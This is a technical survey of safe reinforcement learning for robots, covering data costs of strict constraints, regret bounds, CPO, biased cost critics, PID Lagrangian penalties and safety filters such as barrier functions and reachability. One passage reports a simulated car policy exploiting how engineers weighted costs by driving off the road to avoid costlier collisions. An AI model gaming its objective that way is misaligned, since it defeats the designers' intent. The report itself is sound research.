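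The robot near the hole is in this position, with c* equal to 4 steps, if it cannot assume any link between the floor at 30 cm and the floor at 20 cm. Enough structure removes this problem. When the limits are linear in the action and the starting set includes all sufficiently small actions, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose total loss over N rounds grows only about as fast as √N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the size of the starting set doubles their bound on the loss.

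When actions have delayed consequences, the robot also needs to know which states each action could lead to. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) explain why in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. If the robot wrongly believes that an action could lead to a dangerous state, it may reject the best action forever. If it overlooks a dangerous state that an action can lead to, it will eventually enter that state.

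### The price in data

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data strictness costs in a CMDP, where the limit applies to the expected cost. Their algorithm has to return a policy whose expected reward is within η of the best that the budget d allows. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget slightly, up to d + η. Under strict feasibility, its expected cost must be at most d. With S states, A actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the numbers of samples needed are roughly

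$$n_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\eta^2},\qquad n_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\eta^2\,\zeta^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better than the strict figure.

The slack constant ζ, also called the Slater constant, measures how far below the budget the most cautious possible policy can get:

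$$\zeta=\max_{\pi}\,\big[d-J_c(\pi)\big].$$

If the budget is 12 and the most cautious policy has an expected cost of 2, then ζ = 10.

To see why slack matters, suppose the algorithm's cost estimates could be wrong by Δ. To be sure of staying within d, it has to aim for d − Δ. One way to lower the expected cost by Δ is to use the most cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of trials. Total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this gives up at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)) on average. Keeping the loss below η therefore requires

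$$\Delta\le\eta\,\zeta\,(1-\gamma).$$

With γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. With η = 1 and ζ = 10, relaxed feasibility needs cost estimates accurate to about 1, and strict feasibility needs them accurate to about 0.1. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so strict feasibility takes about 100 times as much data. Halving ζ to 5 lowers the strict tolerance to 0.05 and raises that ratio to about 400. In general, halving ζ quadruples the data needed for strict feasibility and doesn't change the amount needed for relaxed feasibility.

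These bounds concern only the policy the algorithm returns. The algorithm learns from a simulator that gives a next state for any state and action it queries, including a step into the hole, and nothing it does in the simulator counts as a violation.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, require the learner to run whole trials of T steps from the starting state instead of choosing its samples freely. It needs roughly SAT³/η² trials under relaxed feasibility and SAT⁵/(η²ζ²) under strict feasibility, so halving ζ again quadruples the strict figure. The learner may still go over budget while it learns. Liu and colleagues bound the total excess, but they let trials below the budget offset trials above it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound under strict feasibility with the same factor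 of 1/(η²ζ²) for problems that measure long-run average reward without discounting.

### When the limit also applies during learning

A robot at work needs every policy it runs to stay within the limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) presents DOPE+, an algorithm that achieves this by running a safe baseline policy until the uncertainty in its estimates is small enough to fit within the baseline's slack, d − J_c(π₀). If that uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, halving the slack makes the wait about four times as long. During the wait, the robot earns only the baseline's reward.

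Theorists measure such losses by regret, the total reward a learner gives up over all its trials compared with running the best safe policy from the start. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents an algorithm that also keeps the expected cost of every trial within budget. Over N trials, the main part of its regret bound grows as √N divided by the safety margin.

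A better algorithm might reduce these losses, but it could not remove them. Shi and colleagues consider a limit that applies at every step, and assume that the robot knows one safe way to behave. For a world described by a linear model with q features, and for large enough N, they prove that any algorithm that never breaks the limit has a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{q\,T\sqrt{N}}{16\sqrt2},\;\frac{T}{24\,m^2}\right\}.$$

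Here m is the gap between the limit and the highest cost on the known safe path, minus an allowance for uncertain transitions. Halving m quadruples the second term, but that term does not grow with N. In the guarantee for their own algorithm, the margin divides a term that grows with √N, so the effect of a thin margin would keep growing as learning continues. The two results leave open which dependence on the margin is closer to the truth. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that regret must depend on the margin in some way if total violations are to grow more slowly than √N.

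*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) shows that if a robot starts with no known safe behaviour, its total violation grows at least as fast as √(SNT) in the worst case. However, if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear amount, the paper's algorithm learns to recognise these states, and the total almost stops growing.

These bounds all describe the worst case in environments with a finite number of states or a linear structure. They show how the penalty for safety changes with slack, but cannot predict how many trials a particular robot will need. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study what makes some problems much easier than the worst case, though their learner may break the limit while it explores.

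Part of the difficulty is identifying unsafe actions. Ruling out an action that exceeds the safety limit by 0.1 on average takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries. It takes much longer when the danger comes later. Suppose an action is harmless in itself, but one time in 100 it leads to a state where both available actions exceed the limit by 0.1. Ruling out both takes about 200 tries, and the robot reaches that state only once in 100 attempts, so it needs on the order of 20,000 attempts to discover that the original action is unsafe.

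The rest of the difficulty comes from random variation in reward. Let v be the largest variance in total reward among the safe policies, and let Γ be the total difficulty of identifying the unsafe actions. Zuo and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

$$\sqrt{SATNv}+\sqrt{SAT\min\{N,\Gamma\}}.$$

The second term stops growing once N exceeds Γ, when the robot has had enough trials to find the unsafe actions. The first depends only on the variation that remains under safe behaviour, so a safety limit can make learning easier. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a quiet route that always takes the same time and a corridor where occasional crowds make the travel time vary widely. Without a limit, it needs many trips to learn which is faster on average. If the limit keeps it out of the corridor, it doesn't have to learn how long the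 corridor takes.

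## How can an update turn a safe policy into an unsafe one?

A robot tends to underestimate the risk of an updated policy it has not yet run. The new policy may take the robot into states where it has little data. The update also searches for actions with high reward and low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost the robot has underestimated. Over many updates, the robot may also lose safe behaviour it learned earlier.

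### The new policy visits unfamiliar states

If an update makes the race car pass the tyres at half a metre instead of one, its old data may reveal little about the new risk. An exact formula shows what the car would need to know. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy π, compared with following π from the start. For a new policy π′,

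$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over the states that π′ visits. The car can calculate which actions π′ would choose in any state, but it has no record of which states π′ would visit, because π′ has never run. Algorithms usually average over the old policy's states instead. This works well for very small changes and gets worse as the policies differ more.

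Small differences in action also compound over a trial. Suppose the update makes the car turn an extra 0.1° at each decision and nothing corrects the error. At 60 decisions a second and a speed of 2 m/s, the car is about 10 cm off its old path after one second and about 40 cm after two. By then it may be in unfamiliar states. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) notes that agents trained on recorded data typically overestimate rewards in such states. These overestimates can then distort the next update.

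### Limiting the size of each update

One response is to keep each new policy close to the last one. Trust-region methods already did this to protect reward, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the idea to safety costs. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\kappa .$$

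The first condition keeps the estimated cost within the budget d. The second limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, to κ.

Even with perfect estimates of both quantities, the new policy can go over budget, because the first condition uses the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

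where A is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

A simplified argument shows where the square in the denominator comes from. Suppose the new policy chooses the same action as the old one except with probability p at each step. By step t, the chance that the two have parted is at most tp. After that the robot could be anywhere, so using the old policy's states could misjudge the cost advantage by up to 2A. Adding up the discounted errors gives

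$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\cdot tp\cdot 2A=\frac{2p\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Limiting the divergence to κ keeps the average of p over the old policy's states to at most √(κ/2). Substituting √(κ/2) for this average gives the CPO bound.

With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the new policy may choose differently in up to 7% of steps, and the possible excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140 .$$

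If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so a bound of d + 140 rules nothing out. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a κ about 20,000 times smaller, which would let the policy change its choice only about once in 2,000 steps. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the budget, but expected it to change the policy too little to be practical.

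The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst outcome whenever the new policy acts differently from the old one. If a car drifts off its old line, the bound allows for it to end up in the worst possible state and stay there, whereas a real car often steers back.

CPO did much better in simulation than its bound suggests. In one task, robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in every experiment. Most experiments used a padded cost, which included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Without the padding, CPO came close to meeting the true limit. The practical algorithm relies on approximations that can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets both conditions at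 the next update, it ignores reward and only reduces cost.

A newer method from Mestres and colleagues was safer than CPO and earned more reward on the simulated squatting task. Under their theory, if the starting policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ, none of the K updated policies exceeds the limit by more than an amount that depends on the bias and sampling error in the estimates. With δ = 0.001, that probability is at least 90% for 100 updates. More trials reduce the sampling error but do not remove the bias, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight bound on the bias in their estimates. Their experiments also did not meet the theory's conditions on step size and number of trials.

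### Optimisation finds the underestimated costs

When a policy exceeds its cost budget, the algorithm searches for actions with the lowest estimated cost. These are often the actions whose costs are most underestimated, so bias matters more than it would if the update chose actions at random.

Suppose ten actions each have a true future cost of 1, and the cost critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 0.69, and the lowest of 100 would average about 0.50. If the budget is 0.8, all ten actions are unsafe, but there is an 82% chance that at least one looks safe. The robot discovers the error only by taking the action and incurring the cost.

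The error can also spread, because a critic usually learns the cost of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too low, actions that lead to that state also look safer than they are.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether critics underestimate costs in practice by comparing the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 trials of the same policy. In several simulated environments, the critics in both CPO and a method that adjusts a penalty for cost underestimated costs significantly and consistently during training. CPO's limit on the size of updates therefore did not remove the bias.

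These errors are more serious in cost estimates than in reward estimates. As *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out, reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly. Adding 10 to every reward estimate leaves the best action unchanged, but subtracting 10 from every cost estimate can make an unsafe policy appear to be within budget.

The same bias appears when an engineer chooses between complete policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the boldest candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk is underestimated. Their certificate, which is based on policy ratios, has to account for this bias.

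Gao and colleagues correct the bias by storing unsafe states from recent trials. When the robot reaches a state similar to a stored one, the algorithm adds an extra cost that increases with the similarity. It reduces the weight on this extra cost if the cost estimates become too high. This method raises estimates mainly near known hazards, so it should cause less unnecessary caution than raising the cost of everything unfamiliar. But the robot can store an unsafe state only after entering it, so the memory doesn't protect the robot the first time.

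### Penalties that respond too late

Many algorithms enforce the budget with a penalty that changes during training. These Lagrangian methods update the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, and after each round of trials they adjust the penalty weight λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+K_I\,(J_c-d)\}.$$

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below, so there is no need to guess a fixed weight. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a fixed weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

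The penalty weight λ depends on the sum of past violations, so it lags behind the current cost. Suppose the budget is 25, K_I is 0.01, and the cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25 over three rounds. Starting from zero, λ rises to 0.2, then 0.3, and stays at 0.3. It is at its highest when the cost reaches the budget, so further updates keep pushing the cost down. Bringing λ back to zero would then take three rounds at a cost of 15. With no penalty left, later updates can make the policy unsafe again.

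Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to accumulated error, called an integral controller, makes a system swing back and forth when badly tuned. In their experiments, λ lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They also note that the usual convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

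Learning a new skill can cause the same problem. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a Lagrangian method kept a simulated four-legged robot roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Constraint violations then rose sharply because the robot suddenly needed a much larger penalty. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

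Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\}.$$

Here I is the running sum of J_c − d, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, and J_c^prev is the cost in the previous round. The proportional term responds to the current excess. With K_P = 0.02 and the derivative term switched off, λ in the example above would be 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.3. The penalty is stronger at first and weakens as the cost approaches the budget, so the cost is less likely to overshoot.

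The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before a violation. Suppose the cost goes from 10 to 20, still below the budget of 25, and the running sum is zero. With K_D = 0.05, the derivative term adds 0.5 and the proportional term subtracts 0.1, so λ becomes 0.4. An integral controller would still apply no penalty.

In Stooke and colleagues' simulated tasks, proportional control damped most of the oscillations and reduced total violations across a wide range of the integral gain K_I. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) notes that easing the penalty early may also slow convergence.

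PID control still needs careful tuning, especially when a robot has several limits. *LOCU* (2026) found that, on a task with multiple constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the oscillation is worse in methods that use a neural network to set a different penalty for each state.

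### How often policies break the limit during training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tested a new controller that estimates how noise and policy changes disturb the cost and adjusts λ to compensate. On a simulated race-car task, they measured how often the cost was over budget during training with PPO and TRPO, two common learning algorithms that limit the size of updates. With PPO, this violation rate was 81% under the ordinary Lagrangian rule, 72% under PID and 47% under the new controller. With TRPO, the rates were 64%, 49% and 34%.

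The results for PPO varied widely between runs. With two off-policy algorithms on the same task, the new controller reduced violations by only 2 to 4 percentage points compared with PID. Raising one of the new controller's settings from 0.01 to 1 increased the PPO violation rate from 20% to 70%. Even the better results would be unacceptable for a working robot that has to stay within its budget after every update.

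Off-policy algorithms have an additional problem, because the policy that collects the data can differ from the one the algorithm is training. Optimistic exploration, for example, shifts the robot's actions towards those with the highest plausible reward. If this shift ignores the risk of accidents, the robot may cause many of them while collecting data, even if the trained policy is safe.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called COX-Q. When the estimated cost is within budget, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward, but only as far as the remaining budget allows. For example, if the estimated cost is 8, the budget is 10 and the full shift would add 5 to the cost, COX-Q makes 40% of the shift. When the estimated cost is over budget, it searches for a direction that raises the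 estimated reward without raising the estimated cost. The standard version also reduces the maximum shift if recent trials have been over budget.

COX-Q estimates cost with five critics, each of which predicts a range of possible outcomes. To counter underestimation, it can pool their predictions and discard the lowest ones.

The table shows results from two simulated driving tasks with a cost budget close to zero. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during training. The last column for each task counts collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test drives after training.

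| Method | Overtaking: unsafe events in training | Overtaking: test collisions / timeouts | Intersection: unsafe events in training | Intersection: test collisions / timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID penalty | 3,697 | 331 / 0 | 4,969 | 183 / 0 |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 1,570 | 194 / 2 | 1,755 | 33 / 0 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 1,544 | 186 / 1 | 739 | 23 / 1 |
| ORAC (optimistic exploration) | 3,215 | 97 / 887 | 3,589 | 18 / 12 |
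| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 / 0 | 1,123 | 12 / 0 |

COX-Q had far fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC, which also explores optimistically but does not enforce the budget while collecting data. COX-Q also had fewer test collisions than CAL, but more unsafe events in training, so CAL might be the safer choice at first for a robot that learns on the road. This evidence is weak because Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks.

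Controlling exploration helped less when costs were rare. In simulated navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, COX-Q underestimated costs early in training and exceeded the cost budget during both data collection and testing. The exploration directions favored by reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps, so COX-Q usually behaved much like ORAC. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimating costs was the main bottleneck in these tasks.

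They also found that a policy can exploit how engineers define cost. When they gave collisions a higher cost than leaving the road, the car tended to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. They then gave all these events the same cost.

### Faster learning and more violations

Larger updates can improve reward at the expense of safety. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how many times an algorithm updated its policy before adjusting the safety penalty. The algorithm learned from recorded data, so any violations occurred when the finished policy ran in simulation. On a running task, increasing the number of policy updates per adjustment from 10 to 100 raised the average reward from 0.33 to 0.39 and the average cost from 0.14 to 0.97, just below the limit of 1. The cost had a standard deviation of 1.36, so some results were probably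 well over the limit. The gain in reward was small compared with the variation in the results.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports that when a robot trained on recorded data continues learning online, limits on policy changes help to stabilise learning at first but then slow it down.

How the penalty responds also affects this trade-off. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tasks, the cost oscillated above the budget under an integral controller with an integral gain K_I of 0.001. Raising K_I to 0.1 removed the oscillation but lowered the long-term reward, apparently because the penalty swung between extremes and interrupted learning. Adding proportional control at the lower K_I damped most of the oscillation and kept the reward high.

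A looser limit early in training can reduce violations overall. Zhang and colleagues' controller starts with a limit equal to the current safety cost and gradually lowers it to the final budget. In their PPO tests on the race-car task, the schedule that lowered the limit fastest had a violation rate of 63%, compared with 33% to 34% for the two slowest. They argue that enforcing the final budget from the start makes the penalty change abruptly, which leads to overshoot and repeated violations.

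## How can a robot's unsafe actions be blocked one at a time?

A safety filter checks every action before the robot executes it, so it can still protect the robot after an online update has gone wrong. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide a filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when the fallback takes over.

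The monitor has to look ahead, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. It can limit how fast the safety margin shrinks, use advance calculations of which states are still recoverable, or search for an escape plan before every action.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) gives the safety margin in state s. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

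$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h(s),$$

where the designer chooses k. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, with a margin of at least h(0)e^(−kt) after t seconds.

Suppose a robot sets its own speed directly and h is its distance from a wall. With k = 1 per second, it may approach at up to 1 m/s from a metre away but only 0.1 m/s from 10 cm away. Starting at 1 m, it needs at least ln(10)/k, or about 2.3 seconds, to come within 10 cm. With k = 0.2 per second, it needs 11.5 seconds. If the model is perfect, the robot never touches the wall with either value, so the extra nine seconds add no safety. If the model is slightly wrong or the commands take effect late, the slower approach leaves more room for error.

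When a proposed action a_π breaks the condition, the filter executes the closest action that meets it:

$$\min_a \lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big)\ge -k\,h(s).$$

Here f(s) describes how the state changes without any action, and g(s) describes what the action adds. The filter must also choose actions within the motors' limits.

The engineer needs to know f, g and a suitable h, and finding h is often the hardest part. If the action sets the robot's acceleration, plain distance no longer works, because the rate at which the distance shrinks depends only on the robot's present speed. A robot that is half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs a full metre to stop. Its distance from the wall is still positive, but no action can save it. A better choice is

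$$h=x-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where x is the distance, v is the speed towards the wall and b is the braking rate. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Full braking keeps it constant, so a moving robot with a positive margin always has at least one permitted action. If the engineer underestimates b, the robot keeps further from the wall than it has to. If the engineer overestimates b, the robot may crash.

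Cao and colleagues compared several safety methods on four simulated tasks. Their barrier filter used the plain distance to each limit as h, with k = 0.5, and near the limits it often found no permitted action. On a four-legged robot, the filtered policy committed about 17,500 violations in training, compared with about 1,900 for an unfiltered policy. Cao and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped, so this is weak evidence against barrier functions in general, but a filter with an unsuitable h can evidently be worse than no filter. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists the lack of a permitted action as an open problem for these filters.

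### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set that a perfect filter needs, assuming that the worst disturbance occurs at every step.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line of cells towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it then moves at the new speed. The computation first marks every state in which the robot has hit the wall. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.

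Suppose the robot has two free cells ahead and a speed of 3. It can slow to 2 and move through both cells, but at the next step it must move at least one more cell and crashes. The computation therefore marks this state, although the crash is two steps away. With three free cells, the robot can move two cells, then one, and then stop, so that state stays unmarked.

To include disturbances, the computation marks a state if, for every action, some possible disturbance leads to a marked state. The full method also records the size of the margin. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from failure, negative once the robot has failed, and let F(s, a, w) be the next state after action a and disturbance w. Starting from V₀ = ℓ, each pass computes

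$$V_{n+1}(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a\min_w V_n\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

V_n(s) is the smallest margin the robot would have over the next n steps if it acted as well as possible and the disturbances were as bad as possible. The safe set consists of the states where this value never falls below zero. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, which gives the method its name.

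The filter allows an action if the robot would remain in the safe set whatever the disturbance. It intervenes only when waiting any longer could make failure unavoidable, so it doesn't slow the robot's approach as a barrier filter with a small k does. Its conservatism comes from the disturbances the engineer assumes. If the brakes deliver between 2 and 3 m/s² depending on the floor, a robot at 2 m/s needs between 67 cm and 1 m to stop. The filter reserves the full metre even on a floor with good grip.

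The method scales badly because every pass has to visit every state and compare actions and disturbances there. With 100 grid points per dimension, a robot described by one position and one speed has 10,000 states. A robot with six state dimensions has 10¹² states, and a quadrotor with twelve has 10²⁴. A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but the safety proof then holds only if someone can bound the network's errors.

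### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids this computation by considering only the robot's current state. Before each action, it searches for a plan of H actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\lVert a_0-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{j+1}=F(s_j,a_j),\;\; s_j\text{ within the limits},\;\; s_H\in\Omega_{\text{end}} .$$

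F is now a model without disturbances, and Ω_end is a set of states in which the robot can remain safe, such as standing still away from obstacles. The robot executes only the first action of the plan and then searches again. If the next search fails, the robot can follow the rest of the previous plan to Ω_end. One successful search at the start therefore guarantees that the robot always has a safe option, provided the model is exact. If the model is inexact, the filter has to keep a larger margin between the plan and the limits, and this margin usually grows at later steps because prediction errors build up.

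The engineer must supply the model, a bound on its errors and the set Ω_end, and the robot needs a computer fast enough to finish each search in time. Error margins, a small Ω_end and short plans all make the filter more conservative. For example, at 60 decisions a second, a plan of 30 actions lasts half a second, and a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can slow by only 1 m/s in that time. If Ω_end requires the robot to be standing still, the filter keeps it below about 1 m/s even in an empty hall. Doubling the length of the plan doubles this speed limit but makes the search harder.

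In *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*, Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) used planning-based filters as backups for policies that were already learning under cost constraints. They report that the filters reduced violations during learning.

### Filters that adapt to new data

Any of these filters can give the robot more freedom if data show that its model was too pessimistic. In the braking example, if the robot establishes that its brakes always deliver at least 2.5 m/s², the filter needs to reserve only 80 cm to stop from 2 m/s.

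Data can also show that the model was too optimistic. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) estimate how an approximate model's local errors affect safety and adapt a reachability filter to allow for them, which makes the filter more conservative. This adaptation protects the robot from a wrong model but does not necessarily let it explore more widely.

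Dyna-SAuR, from Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, does loosen its filter as data arrive. The engineer only has to define failure and provide some initial data. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It trains seven neural networks to predict the robot's next state. Where their predictions disagree strongly, it treats the model as uncertain.
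2. It trains a filter inside this learned model, where failures do no damage. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the simulated robot stays both safe and within the region where the model is certain. Leaving that region or failing costs 100 and ends the trial.
3. It trains the robot's policy under this filter, using both the model and the real environment.
4. It adds the new real data to the training set. The region where the model is certain usually grows, so the next filter can allow more.

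The filter's output is a vector u with a length between 0 and 1, which divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An action a is allowed if

$$w\cdot a\ge b,\qquad w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2},\qquad b=(2\lVert u\rVert_2-1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

For a cart whose only action is a push between −1 (full force left) and 1 (full force right), u = 0.25 forbids only leftward pushes above half force, while u = −0.75 requires a leftward push of at least half force. A longer u forbids more, so training slightly penalizes its length to discourage unnecessary restrictions. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked well but the robot performed worse.

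Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks with ten runs each. On both, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, one of which had no safety mechanism. In CartPole, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than the two other safe learning methods. On Walker, a two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional state, it performed about as well as a Lagrangian method.

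The failure counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. On a real robot, somebody would have to collect this data safely first. The method also gives no certificate, because the learned model may be wrong in places where all seven networks agree. On Walker, performance stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method struggles to expand the region where the model is certain when the state has many dimensions.

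### Blending in a safe policy

Most filters leave an action alone until it fails the safety check and then override it. Cao and colleagues' method, AutoSafe, mixes in a safe action earlier:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\lambda)\,a_\pi+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}} .$$

The safe action comes from a conventional controller with a certified region around its resting point, from which it can recover. The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is scaled to run from 1 well inside the region to 0 at the boundary where the safe controller takes over completely:

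$$\lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

The algorithm learns p along with the policy. A larger p gives the learned policy more control until the robot is close to the boundary, but does not move the boundary. At half the full margin, for example, λ is 38% with p = 1 and 8% with p = 5.

Blending reduces the problem of flat learning signals, because a change in the proposal still changes the executed action whenever λ is below 1. It also scales down the random variation in the policy's actions by a factor of 1 − λ, so the robot explores less as it nears the boundary. But blending alone does not guarantee safety, because a mixture that is only partly safe can still cause a failure, so AutoSafe relies on the complete takeover at the boundary for its guarantee. AdaLam, another method that blends two policies, adjusts the weight only to improve performance. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it averaged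 about 47,000 violations on a simulated quadrotor, though the number varied widely between runs.

AutoSafe had no violations in the main results on any of the four simulated tasks, with five runs per task. This result depended partly on where the team placed the boundary. The table compares AutoSafe with a filter that switches abruptly to the same safe controller. A threshold of 0 puts the boundary at the edge of the certified region, and higher values move it inwards. Each cell shows the average reward and number of violations.

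| Threshold | Quadrotor: AutoSafe | Quadrotor: abrupt switch | Four-legged robot: AutoSafe | Four-legged robot: abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 / 1.0 | 143 / 53.6 | 3,485 / 1.0 | 1,559 / 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 564 / 0.2 | 14 / 30.4 | 2,550 / 0.6 | 2,073 / 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 / 0 | 18 / 50.0 | 2,015 / 0 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 694 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 1,479 / 0 | 1,970 / 0 |

Blending helped most on the quadrotor, where the policy with the abrupt switch learned very little. On the four-legged robot, tightening the threshold from 0 to 0.5 eliminated AutoSafe's last violations but reduced its reward by about 40%. At 0.75, the abrupt switch earned more reward than AutoSafe. The violations at a threshold of 0 show that the safe controller could not always recover from the edge of its certified region. Its certificate relies on a simplified linear model of each robot.

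### Certifying short action sequences

Even a reliable filter can prevent a robot from finishing its task, because the closest safe action may not advance the task. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) addresses this problem for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into short sequences of actions and can therefore propose different sequences in the same situation. The method draws eight sequences, discards those that fail a safety check, and executes the remaining one that a critic ranks highest. If none passes, it uses a fallback.

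The safety check covers the whole sequence and a backup manoeuvre after it, such as braking. At every predicted step j, it requires

$$h_j-e-q_j-r_j\ge 0 .$$

Here h_j is the predicted gap between the robot and a hazard, e allows for errors in the robot's predicted position, and q_j allows for errors in the hazard's. The term r_j is an extra margin that stops the gap from shrinking too fast, as in a barrier function. If the predicted gap is 30 cm and the allowances are 5 cm and 15 cm, the true gap is at least 10 cm, provided both errors stay within their allowances.

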